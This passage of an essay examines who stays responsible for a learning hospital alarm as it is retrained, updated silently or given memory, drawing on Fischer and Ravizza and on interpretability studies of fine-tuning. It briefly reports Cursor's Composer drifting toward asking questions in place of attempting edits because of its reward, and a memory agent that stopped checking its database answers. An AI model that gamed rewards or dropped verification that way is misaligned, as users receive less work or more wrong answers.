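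The software learns from nurses' dismissals, but nurses can dismiss pages for different reasons. If they dismiss a page only after examining the patient, the threshold reflects how patients turned out, but if they dismiss pages from the corridor because the ward is short-staffed, it reflects the staffing. Both wards could have the same rule and end up with the same threshold, so we can distinguish their mechanisms only if we count the nurses who train the alarm as part of the mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give some support for this, since they apply their conditions to the people and the machine together.

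Counting possible corrections as part of the mechanism would make almost any machine look responsive. Nobody had reset the threshold by that October night, even though someone would surely have noticed eventually that the ward had received no pages for a month, and reset it. A correction that would have happened later is as irrelevant to the actual process as the idle chip in Jones's brain. Reviews that did take place belong to the mechanism, but a monthly meeting can only respond to a series of missed patients, and is too slow to help someone whose breathing is failing now.

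Investigators judging a single night should hold the alarm's present settings fixed. To judge whether the hospital kept control of the alarm from January to October, they also need to hold fixed the rule and the staff.

### Whether human learning is the same

A defender of the learning rule can reply that people learn too. A nurse who has answered 30 false alarms may walk more slowly to the next one, but we wouldn't say she has acquired a new mechanism. She still acts from the same faculty of practical reasoning, which includes her ability to learn from experience. The defender can then ask why the alarm should be treated differently.

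The reply is right that learning doesn't by itself create a new mechanism, but that doesn't justify judging the alarm by how it would act if its past had been different. Holding the present state fixed gives a sensible verdict on both the nurse and the alarm. The nurse's present state includes every lesson from those 30 false alarms, but she can still correct what she has learned when the case in front of her calls for it. If she sees that the patient's lips are blue, she can run. Investigators will therefore find that she would respond, without having to imagine a different past for her. With the alarm's present state fixed, no further fact about a patient who scores 0.80 can make it send a page.

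The comparison also fails because new learning can damage what an artificial network already knows. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that in the human brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex adjusts its connections gradually. An artificial network spreads what it has learned over shared weights, so new training can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A nurse who learns about a new drug doesn't usually lose the ability to recognise a stroke, but after a network is retrained, someone has to check that it has kept its earlier abilities.

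A person's learning also changes only that person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of systems built around large language models (LLMs), notes that one set of weights may serve millions of users with different histories. If a vendor trained one shared alarm on every hospital's dismissals, those made by tired nurses in one city could make the alarm less sensitive for patients in another.

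In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) sees a deeper difference in what a machine can learn. If a weapon gets better at not killing innocent people, he thinks it has learned to follow non-moral stand-ins for the moral rule, such as firing only at armed figures in a certain uniform, and that its moral discernment hasn't improved because it has none. His argument depends on the claim that moral properties don't reduce to physical ones, which philosophers dispute. The ward example supports a simpler version of the argument without that claim. The software receives the same signal from a dismissal whether the nurse examined a healthy patient or just wanted quiet, whereas a human colleague could ask her which it was.

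Miller also suggests that blocking a weapon from learning during a mission may make it less unpredictable. The hospital could similarly freeze the alarm's threshold during each shift and raise it only after a senior nurse has reviewed the dismissals. The alarm would then use one threshold all night, and a person would have judged each change before it took effect.

### Learning by changing the weights

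Most language models in service already work in this stop-and-start way. Developers adjust the weights in large batches before deployment, according to Transformer. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says, "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust." A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users.

The coding company Cursor is an exception. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The rewards depend on whether users accept or reject each suggestion. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at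 a 28% higher rate. Raising the ward alarm's threshold could produce similar figures. A missing code suggestion does the user little harm, but fewer pages from the alarm could mean either fewer false alarms or more missed patients.

Composer, another Cursor model, carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version every five hours. They turn users' reactions into rewards, use these to calculate changes to all the weights, test the new version for serious regressions and then deploy it. Even at this pace, each version's weights stay fixed until the next version replaces it, so there is always a definite set of weights to test.

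Composer went wrong in much the same way as the imaginary alarm. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Training therefore pushed it towards asking users clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and its rate of editing fell. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. By then both the weights and the learning rule had changed, but there was still a team that watched the editing rate and could correct the rule. That is a good reason to include staff when judging control over several weeks. Their correction could only help later users, though. If a programmer had already asked for an edit and received a question, that response came from the weights in use at the time.

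Frequent updates also make forgetting a practical problem. IBM describes three common remedies:

- Replay mixes earlier examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data.
- Regularisation limits how far important weights can move.
- Dynamic architectures add new capacity for new skills.

A well-known form of regularisation, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

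total error = error on new data + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's new value, θᵢ* is its old one, Fᵢ estimates how much that weight mattered to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages large changes to important weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the new version will still send a page for every patient the old version caught. Engineers can add replay or regularisation to ordinary retraining, but using them to let a model learn indefinitely without forgetting is still a research problem.

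*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as several learning processes, one inside another. In its prototype, HOPE, some parts change quickly and others slowly, and one module learns its own method of updating. Experience therefore changes the learning rule too, which makes the rule harder to hold fixed. Investigators would have to go back to the outer rule the engineers wrote, which might be far removed from anything that happened on a given night.

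Other experiments let a language model direct its own training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write out its implications and train on what it had written. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, 39.7% after also training on its own implications, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning had taught it to write more useful ones. The model gradually lost earlier knowledge over a sequence of such edits, and evaluating each edit took 30 to 45 seconds.

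Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights tools to edit them directly, without training. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems. A smaller model in the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each session began with the original weights, so the same model did the editing every time. If an edited model made the next edit, the learner and the learning rule would change together. Both methods are still at the laboratory stage.

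### Training at the moment of use

In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights while it processes the input it has to answer. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that compresses the text it is given into its weights by repeatedly predicting the next word and learning from its errors. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the model writes information from the prompt into a set of "fast" weights before it answers. Many such methods discard the changes afterwards.

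The computation needed for training limits what a model can change at this stage. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that one training step on all the relevant weights, for an input of 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. Its method therefore updates only one group of weights. This kind of training is still experimental. The end-to-end study used models with 3 billion weights, and *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) used models with up to 1.3 billion, both far smaller than leading commercial models.

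Test-time training changes what investigators should hold fixed, even for a single night. An alarm might train briefly on each patient's notes before it gives a score. If investigators kept the weights it had after reading one patient's notes and then gave it another patient's readings, they would be testing a combination of weights and readings that never occurs on the ward. They should fix the starting weights and the training procedure, and let the final weights vary with the patient. The learning rule is part of the mechanism here because it runs between the reason and the response, whereas in the threshold alarm it had finished running before the patient's score arrived.

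### Memory beside frozen weights

A component can also learn by storing experience outside the network. The software saves a record of each task and, when a similar task comes up, adds the most relevant records to the model's input. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most LLM agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) run with frozen weights because continual updates are costly and complex. Stored memory is therefore how deployed agents ordinarily learn from experience, and commercial chatbots that keep notes about their users already use it.

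*Memento-Skills* gives a formula for how such an agent chooses an action:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

The left side is the probability of action a in situation s, given the memory M. On the right, μ is the probability of retrieving stored case c, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes the action after seeing that case. Suppose an alarm's memory holds some cases in which a patient collapsed and others in which a page was dismissed. The model pages with probability 0.9 after retrieving a collapse and 0.1 after retrieving a dismissed page. If it retrieves a collapse 90% of the time, the probability of a page is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If dismissed pages then fill the memory and it retrieves a collapse only 20% of the time, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The same patient is now much less likely to get help, even though the model's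 weights have not changed. The present settings must therefore include the memory as it stood that night.

Learning while in use can improve performance a lot. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts on its work and later corrections. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only consult a fixed set of documents.

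In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared memory with weight updates on 109 tasks, including repairing software and correcting database queries. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it. The frozen agent succeeded on 28.8% of attempts. Weight updates by reinforcement learning raised this to 37.0%, the best form of memory to 49.4%, and the two together to 51.6%.

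Memory also made the agent check the current case less often. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to check them. By the last task of one run, it skipped the check in all 16 attempts, while the frozen agent checked every time. The checks didn't help on that task, where every attempt failed because the grader required the rows in an order that the instructions hadn't specified. But across all the database tasks, memory led to more wrong submissions, even as it raised the success rate. Adding weight updates restored much of the checking. An alarm with the corresponding fault would rely on what happened to similar patients and stop using tonight's blood test.

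Mirtaheri and colleagues also ran the same tasks in five different orders, which held the learning rule fixed while varying the history. One agent kept records of its successes and discarded the oldest when its memory was full. On a set of simulated laboratory measurements, the standard error of its average success rate was 5.9 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 points between orders. For the frozen agent it was less than 2. An agent that kept its earliest successes instead varied far less than the first, by about 4 points. These estimates are rough because they come from only five orders. A hospital that tested a learning alarm on a single sequence of patients could easily mistake a lucky sequence for a good learning rule.

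## Whether responsibility accepted at certification carries over to a changed component

Tests can show that the hospital's alarm responded to reasons on a given night, but not who is responsible for it. The medical director accepted responsibility for the alarm when she certified it in January. It has changed three times since then, and she has not signed anything new. Whether her acceptance still holds depends on what she accepted.

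### Taking responsibility for a kind of mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza set three conditions for taking responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise:

- The person sees that her decisions have effects in the world.
- She sees that others may fairly praise or blame her for those effects.
- She bases both views on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Most people come to meet these conditions as they grow up. Fischer describes a gradual moral education in which children learn that their choices affect what happens around them, and that other people may reasonably resent or respect them for those choices.

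Once people have taken responsibility for ordinary practical reasoning, they are responsible for every act that results from it, including acts they never considered in advance. This suits the hospital, because the director can't approve every page the alarm sends. But it also means her responsibility in October depends on how broad a kind of mechanism she took responsibility for in January.

If the director accepted responsibility only for "this network, with these weights and this software", her acceptance ended with the fine-tuning in March. If she accepted it for "the alarm, as our staff and the vendor maintain it", her acceptance may have lasted until the network was replaced in September. If she accepted it for "whatever the hospital uses to page nurses", her acceptance would still hold even if the hospital had switched to a program that paged nurses at random. She can word her statement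 as broadly as she likes, so the wording alone can't determine how far her responsibility extends.

A better limit is what she was in a position to understand. Fischer and Ravizza require evidence only for the person's view of herself, and in their 2000 replies they say she needn't know everything about the mechanism's inner workings. The director can therefore accept an alarm without being able to interpret its weights. Tracing also requires that someone be in a position to understand what the system can do. In January the director had test results for one alarm, which gave her no evidence about a program that pages at random. To accept a wider kind, she would need evidence about that kind, such as how the vendor tests its updates and how often those tests have missed serious faults.

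The director doesn't need to predict everything the alarm will do to accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin know they are relying on chance, and can't blame the coin for the result. The director could likewise accept responsibility for an alarm that keeps learning, provided she knew that it learned and roughly how that could go wrong.

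The conditions also seem to let people escape responsibility by refusing to accept it. Alfred Mele raises this problem using the example of Phil, who has become convinced that nobody is responsible for anything but still cares about other people's welfare. Fischer and Ravizza reply that Phil isn't responsible for what he does, because he doesn't see himself as a fair target for blame or praise. Their reply is hard to accept when applied to a software vendor, which could then avoid responsibility for its updates just by sincerely denying it.

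Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition is better here because it requires only that someone be in a position to understand that others may blame them. An engineer who knows that nurses rely on her code is in that position, even if she thinks it is someone else's job to worry. Their verdict on the weapon's programmers, who know its limits but leave its use to the commanders, is stricter than the definition, but the definition gives the more sensible result for the vendor.

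### Three judgements that can come apart

Suppose the alarm missed a patient in February, before any of the changes. Whether the director or a nurse was responsible depends on what the alarm was like then and on what they knew and did. The fine-tuning in March can't change this. It may produce an alarm that would have caught the same patient, but that shows only that a better alarm was possible, not that anyone should have had one in February.

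A change can, however, invalidate a judgement about whether the alarm now responds to reasons. The staff have to test the alarm to find out, and no one's signature affects whether it does.

Who now owns the alarm is a separate question. An update might improve the alarm in every respect but leave it with no owner, because nobody at the hospital knows about the new version and the vendor's staff assume the hospital is responsible for it. But if the director knew that the threshold would rise each time a nurse dismissed a page, and approved this, the alarm is still hers even after it has become nearly useless.

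The director can own the alarm without deserving blame for every patient it misses. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish being responsible from being blameworthy, since people can be responsible for morally neutral acts. If she took reasonable care and the alarm still missed someone, she may have to answer for it without having done anything wrong.

### Silent updates as covert manipulation

Michael Bratman imagines a neurosurgeon operating on his brain without his knowledge or consent. The operation gives him a new set of desires that fit together well, so that he wants to be moved by the desires that do move him. The set is also strongly responsive to reasons. Bratman thinks the surgeon has done something wrong but may still have created a responsible person. Fischer and Ravizza reply that he isn't responsible, "at least not at first", but that he could become responsible, perhaps soon after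 the operation, by finding out about it and accepting his new desires.

Fischer and Ravizza support this with the case of Mary, who has always defended a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly gives her the opposite view. Mary would change her mind again if she recognised a good reason to, but they don't think her new opinions are hers yet.

The vendor's May update is a similar case. Suppose the new line of code had been an improvement. If responsiveness is enough, as Bratman suggests, the director is as responsible for the new version as she was for the old one. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, she isn't responsible for what the new version does until she learns of the change and accepts it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Fischer and Ravizza, and compare a system that nobody properly understands and endorses to a manipulated person, whose behaviour responds to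 someone's reasons but not to his own.

Bratman suspects that the disagreement depends on what reasons are. If reasons are objective facts that don't depend on what a person wants, responding to them may be enough. Fischer and Ravizza answer that it still matters how someone came to respond to them.

The hospital can side with Fischer and Ravizza without settling that dispute, because a director who doesn't know about an update can't warn the nurses, repeat the tests or switch the alarm off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone can prevent harm, as well as that someone can be blamed afterwards. Signing the certification in January doesn't ensure that anyone can prevent harm from an update in May.

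The comparison with manipulation is imperfect in three ways. First, Mary's surgeon changes the values with which she would judge the operation, while the vendor leaves the director's judgement intact, so she can assess and refuse the update once she hears about it. Second, the director may have signed a contract that lets the vendor make changes without notice, whereas Bratman's patient agreed to nothing. Signing it means she consented to the updates, but doesn't enable her to understand what they do. Third, some changes are too minor to count. Fischer and Ravizza's cases involve "crucial inputs" or direct interference with a person's reasoning, and an unannounced spelling correction on the alarm's screen is neither.

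Unlike the director, the nurses may have been able to find the patient without the alarm. In Fischer and Ravizza's case of Judith, scientists secretly give a woman who has always been peaceful an extremely strong urge to hit a friend. She could resist it if that were the only way to save the Earth from nuclear annihilation. Bratman holds her responsible for giving in, but Fischer and Ravizza think this is too severe. Similarly, a nurse who trusts a silent alarm might still have gone to the patient if she had heard him choking. That isn't much of a reason to blame her for staying away when she heard nothing and didn't know that anyone had changed the alarm.

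Even full knowledge may not give someone control. Suppose a woman agrees to be implanted with a chip that makes some of her decisions. She has seen evidence that the chip responds well to reasons, and she accepts that others may blame her for what it leads her to do. She seems to meet all of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, yet it is doubtful that she guides her own behaviour when the chip decides. If she doesn't, the director's informed signature wouldn't give her guidance control over the alarm, even in January. A defender of the theory could say that the director exercises control by choosing the alarm, supervising it and keeping the power to stop it. This answer is reasonable, but it makes her control depend on her continued supervision, which a silent update undermines.

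### Updates as routine maintenance

A vendor might prefer to compare its updates to servicing a car. When a mechanic fits new brake pads, the driver remains responsible for her driving, and nobody expects her to inspect the pads first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that pilots must also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Perhaps the director accepted the alarm in January along with whatever upkeep it would need.

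This is convincing for changes that restore a machine to a known condition. With new pads, the car should stop as it did when the old ones were new, so the driver's knowledge of its braking still holds. If the mechanic swapped the brake and accelerator pedals instead, nobody would say that the driver had accepted this by booking a service. Responsibility for a resulting crash would trace back to the mechanic, as it would to someone who had tampered with the brakes. Fine-tuning can be more like swapping the pedals than replacing the pads, because it may change which patients the alarm recognises while nurses go on using it as before.

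Even a correct repair can mislead people who don't know about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that reads 10% too high. When the tank holds 1,000 litres, the gauge reads 1,100, and a crew who know about the error divide by 1.1 to get the right amount. If a mechanic fixes the gauge without telling them, it will read 1,000, but the crew will still divide by 1.1 and conclude that they have about 909 litres. They may then refuel unnecessarily.

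The mistake would be more dangerous if the gauge had always shown 10% too little. The crew would have learned to divide by 0.9, so if the mechanic repaired it without telling them, they would take a correct reading of 900 litres to mean 1,000. In both cases the repair makes the gauge more accurate but leaves the crew worse at judging how much fuel they have. Since the tracking condition applies to the people and the machine together, the hospital can't assume that a more accurate network makes the alarm safer.

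The director could therefore accept some updates in advance, as a driver accepts servicing. Each update would have to leave what she knows about the alarm's strengths and weaknesses accurate, or come with a warning early enough for her and the nurses to adjust. The vendor would also have to let her check whether her knowledge is still accurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers are obliged not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult for users. A vendor that changes the alarm without even updating the version number fails to meet this obligation, because the hospital doesn't know there is anything to check.

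### What people could have foreseen

If nobody was properly in control on the October night, responsibility may still trace back to an earlier decision. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009) describes a drunk driver, Dan, who runs over a pedestrian on his way home from a party. Dan is responsible only because he controlled whether he drank and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility derivative, and *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo 2014) notes that theories of responsibility rely on tracing to account for it.

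Manuel Vargas (2005) argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* that many apparently good cases of tracing fail the requirement of foresight. If he is right, philosophers must give up tracing, revise the requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

One of his cases is Jeff, who decides at 15 to behave like a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. It works, and the behaviour becomes part of his character. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off a group of employees rudely and insensitively, without giving it a thought. Most people would hold him responsible. But if his character now leaves him unable to act otherwise, his responsibility has to trace back to his decision at 15, when he couldn't have foreseen laying anyone off.

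Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control, since we normally assume that even a thorough jerk can choose not to act like one. Their main reply is that what he could foresee depends on how we describe the outcome. At 15 he couldn't have foreseen that he would lay off those employees on that day, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think this is enough. Vargas considers a version in which Jeff thinks his new behaviour is "cool". Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he should still have expected it to hurt people.

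The same reply applies to the alarm. In January the director could have foreseen that a later version might miss patients the January version would have caught, even though she couldn't have foreseen that the vendor would start treating missing breathing rates as normal or that a patient's sensor would slip off in October.

But if the outcome can be described very broadly, the requirement rules nothing out. Anyone who buys software can foresee that something may go wrong one day, and that can't make them responsible for everything that does. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the person could foresee the outcome in enough detail to take a precaution. Someone who foresees that an update may affect patients with incomplete readings can test for that, while someone who foresees only that something may go wrong can do nothing except not buy the alarm. Jeff's case fits this standard too,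 since he could have avoided treating people badly by not practising behaving that way.

By this standard, the vendor's engineer was in the best position to foresee what happened on the October night. She knew what her line of code did with a missing breathing rate, and she could have tested it on patients with loose sensors or asked a nurse. The hospital staff who fine-tuned the network in March couldn't have foreseen her change, but they could have foreseen that their records reflected doctors' habits as well as patients' illnesses. They may therefore be responsible for a patient the alarm missed for that reason.

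The director could foresee that the vendor, which ran the alarm on its own servers, might change it. If she never asked for notice of changes, she may be partly responsible for the missed patient. If she did ask, and the vendor broke a promise to notify her, the responsibility shifts to the vendor. The nurse could foresee only that any alarm sometimes misses a patient. If the hospital had told her to make regular rounds as a precaution and she stopped because the alarm seemed reliable, she is responsible for that decision. Otherwise, nothing she did or failed to do earlier makes her responsible for the missed patient.

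### Matthias's responsibility gap

In each of these cases, somebody chose or wrote the change and could have thought about its effects. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this is no longer true when a machine learns for itself. He says that people have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but that neither can in principle predict the future behaviour of an autonomous, learning machine, so neither can be responsible for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

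Robert Sparrow similarly concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, as Veluwenkamp (2022) recounts in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. The laws of war require that someone be responsible for deaths in war, but Sparrow finds it unsatisfactory to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible if such a weapon did something we would normally call a war crime. Other philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist.

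A component that learns can still be predictable, so Matthias is too quick to infer unpredictability from learning. The alarm with the rising threshold learns in use, but anyone who reads its rule can work out when it will fall silent. He is also too quick to infer the absence of responsibility from unpredictability. Someone who tosses a coin can't predict the result, and Dan couldn't predict which pedestrian he would hit, but either can be responsible for what happens. Likewise, if the director knows that an alarm may learn to ignore certain patients, and installs it without any way of noticing this, she can be responsible when it does.

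The argument is stronger for a machine that learns to fail in a way that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. In that case, perhaps nobody is responsible. This also happens with ordinary machines, as when a part breaks because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, but learning machines could make such cases more common. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, agree with Matthias that nobody can precisely predict how a system will behave over time if it keeps learning from its surroundings. They treat this as a problem to solve through design, partly by matching each person's responsibility to their ability and authority to control the system.

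The director's position in October doesn't meet that requirement. She has accepted responsibility for the alarm, but the vendor can change it without her permission. The hospital could fix this by letting her delay updates and restore an earlier version, or by making the vendor answer for changes she can't stop.

Veluwenkamp distinguishes cases where nobody is responsible from cases where someone is responsible but nobody can tell who. The vendor's engineer may be responsible for the missed patient even if the vendor has overwritten her version and kept no record of who wrote it. Better records would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help if nobody was responsible.

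The other distinction concerns which reasons a system should track. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, while a motivating reason is what actually moves a person to act. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason but not a normative one. Several researchers have interpreted tracking as responding to people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must mean responding to normative reasons, because even a drug addict acts on motives but lacks the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping.

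His argument shows what may have gone wrong in March. The fine-tuned alarm gives a patient a higher score when a doctor orders a certain blood test, so it responds partly to what the doctor believes. The normative reason to send a nurse is that the patient is deteriorating, whether or not any doctor has noticed. The alarm may have become worse at tracking normative reasons by following the doctors' thinking more closely.

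Some researchers also use tracking to decide who is responsible, on the principle that a system is under the control of the people whose reasons it tracks. Veluwenkamp objects that this fails if all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply to everyone in the same way. My reason to visit my mother, that she is my mother, isn't agent-neutral because it refers to me. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, a patient's failing breathing would give the vendor as much reason as the director to want a nurse at the bedside, so the alarm's response to it couldn't show which of them was responsible.

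The solution Veluwenkamp finds most plausible uses tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts. If he is right, evidence that the alarm works as well in October as it did in January doesn't show that the director is still responsible for it. The hospital would have to find out who understood each change, who could have stopped it, and whether anyone accepted the version running that night.

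## Experiments that look inside retrained networks

Anyone responsible for the fine-tuned alarm needs to know what the fine-tuning did, but nobody can tell this from a list of new weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which calculations a network's weights perform, and some have compared networks before and after further training. They call these calculations "mechanisms", but Fischer and Ravizza use the word differently.

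*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists a network's internal mechanisms as features, circuits and learned algorithms. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something, such as low oxygen. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a task, and an algorithm is the procedure the circuit follows. The field of mechanistic interpretability takes its name from causal mechanisms, which *Mechanistic?* (2024) defines as functions that turn some of a model's variables into others in a lawlike way.

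For Fischer and Ravizza, the mechanism is the whole process that leads to an act. In the alarm, that process runs from the sensor through the software, the network and the threshold to the pager, so a circuit is at most one part of it. Even a perfect study of the network's circuits would have missed the vendor's May update, which was outside the network. But if the network itself has changed, studying its circuits can help explain why it responds as it does, and therefore how it may respond to patients it has not been tested on.

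### Tracing a circuit and swapping its outputs

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how a language model tracks objects in boxes. The model is given a description of which object is in each of seven boxes and must then output what one of them contains. The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions, one trained on conversations and two on arithmetic. Although the arithmetic training had nothing to do with boxes, it raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%.

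They looked for the circuit among the model's attention heads, which are small units that move information from one word's position to another's. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and note the probability it gives to the right answer.
2. Run it on a text with different boxes and objects, and save its activations, the numbers that its parts produce.
3. Run it on the first text again, but replace the signal passing between two parts with the saved one. If the probability of the right answer drops sharply, that connection carries information the task needs.
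4. Work backwards from the answer to find the heads that feed those already found.
5. Replace the outputs of all the other heads with their averages, and check whether the remaining heads can still do the task.

This produced a circuit of 72 heads. Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone |
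|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored almost zero, so the 72 heads still mattered after fine-tuning. To find out why the arithmetic models did better, the researchers gave the original model and a fine-tuned one the same text, and inserted some of the fine-tuned heads' outputs into the original. Inserting the outputs of only the heads that fetch the object's name raised the original model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned one. This is better evidence of sameness than a matching list of heads, because it shows the original model could use what the fine-tuned heads produced.

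Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit. But when they traced the circuits of the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, roughly the original 72 and a hundred more. Goat-7B answered correctly on at least nine of every hundred texts where the original circuit alone would have failed. Evidence about the original circuit doesn't explain those answers. The study also covers only one task.

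*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examined connections instead of heads. It scored each connection by its influence on the model's predictions and kept the top 5%. Fine-tuning added and removed connections mainly in the middle layers and left the early layers almost unchanged. Unlike the earlier work, the paper calls the result a new circuit. Whether fine-tuning keeps the old circuit therefore depends partly on whether researchers compare the parts or the connections between them.

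### When the old ability survives but the output changes

An old circuit can also survive without controlling the output. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023) trained small models to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning at low learning rates, which keep each weight change small, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's. They call such a thin addition to the old ability a "wrapper".

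They also trained models to write simple stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. After one form of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories had a twist. When the researchers trained it to write twists again, the share rose to 56% after 30 steps. A control model that had never seen twists also began at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps, so the first model had evidently kept some of its old ability.

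Suppose that the alarm's network still calculates how fast a patient's breathing is slowing, as it did in January, but fine-tuning has added a wrapper that lowers the score unless a doctor has ordered a blood test. A researcher could correctly report that the January circuit is still there, but the alarm would not page anyone about a patient whose breathing was failing if no blood test had been ordered. The surviving circuit is like a hypnotised person's unused powers. The wrapper is part of the process that actually operated, so investigators must hold it fixed too.

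Changing only a few neurons may still produce a new mechanism, because the size of a change inside the network is a poor guide to its effect on patients, as the vendor's one line of code showed. Finding that the old circuit is still there therefore doesn't establish that January's test results still apply. It does suggest that engineers could restore the old behaviour quickly, but also that later training could revive a fault the hospital thought it had removed.

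### Networks that ignore the same changes

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, avoid counting parts altogether. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both ignore the same changes to the input. Suppose researchers list some changes, such as replacing a photograph's background or altering the animal's shape. Let I(θ) be the set of listed changes that don't increase the error of a network with weights θ. Two networks are similar if

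I(θ₁) = I(θ₂)

By this definition, a network that recognises wolves by their shape differs from one that recognises them by the snow, even if both label every ordinary photograph correctly. Despite its name, this is a test of behaviour, and it comes close to comparing responsiveness profiles by type of reason. It also avoids the problem of many small updates, since equality between sets is transitive. In practice that problem partly returns, because researchers have to decide how small an increase in error counts as none. Two networks may also respond differently to a change that nobody listed.

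Lubana and colleagues used the definition to check whether fine-tuning stops a network from relying on a misleading cue. They trained an image classifier on photographs of ten kinds of object and added a small box to 60% of the photographs. The box's position indicated the kind of object. They then fine-tuned the classifier on 2,500 photographs without boxes. After fine-tuning, it correctly classified 75.7% of photographs without a box, but only 23.6% when the box was in a random place. When they kept the box and swapped the photograph behind it, the classifier still chose the object indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. Tests using only photographs without boxes would have suggested that the fine-tuning had worked.

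The researchers also designed a training method that pushes the weights away from those of the original network. After this training, accuracy was 74.1% without a box and 73.4% with a misplaced one, and the classifier gave the box's answer only 8.75% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. So training can remove the reliance on the box, but ordinary fine-tuning may leave it in place. Similarly, if the hospital retrained its alarm on patients without blood tests, the alarm might still rely on doctors' orders.

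### A shared dictionary of features

The circuit-tracing methods start from a chosen task. Researchers can instead use a crosscoder, which describes two models with a single dictionary of features, to look for any differences between them.

Researchers give the two models the same text and record their activations at one layer. An encoder, itself a small network, turns each pair of recordings into a list of strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary, most of them zero. Each feature j also has two directions, which are lists of numbers showing how it appears in each model's activations. The crosscoder uses the same strengths, f_j, to rebuild both:

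old activations ≈ Σ_j f_j × d_j(old)

new activations ≈ Σ_j f_j × d_j(new)

(Each sum also has a constant added.) Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the rebuilt activations accurate while using few features at a time. Researchers then compare the lengths of a feature's two directions:

Δ_j = ½ × (1 + (length of d_j(new) − length of d_j(old)) / the greater length)

A score near 0 suggests that the new model has lost the feature, near ½ that both models have it, and near 1 that the new model has gained it.

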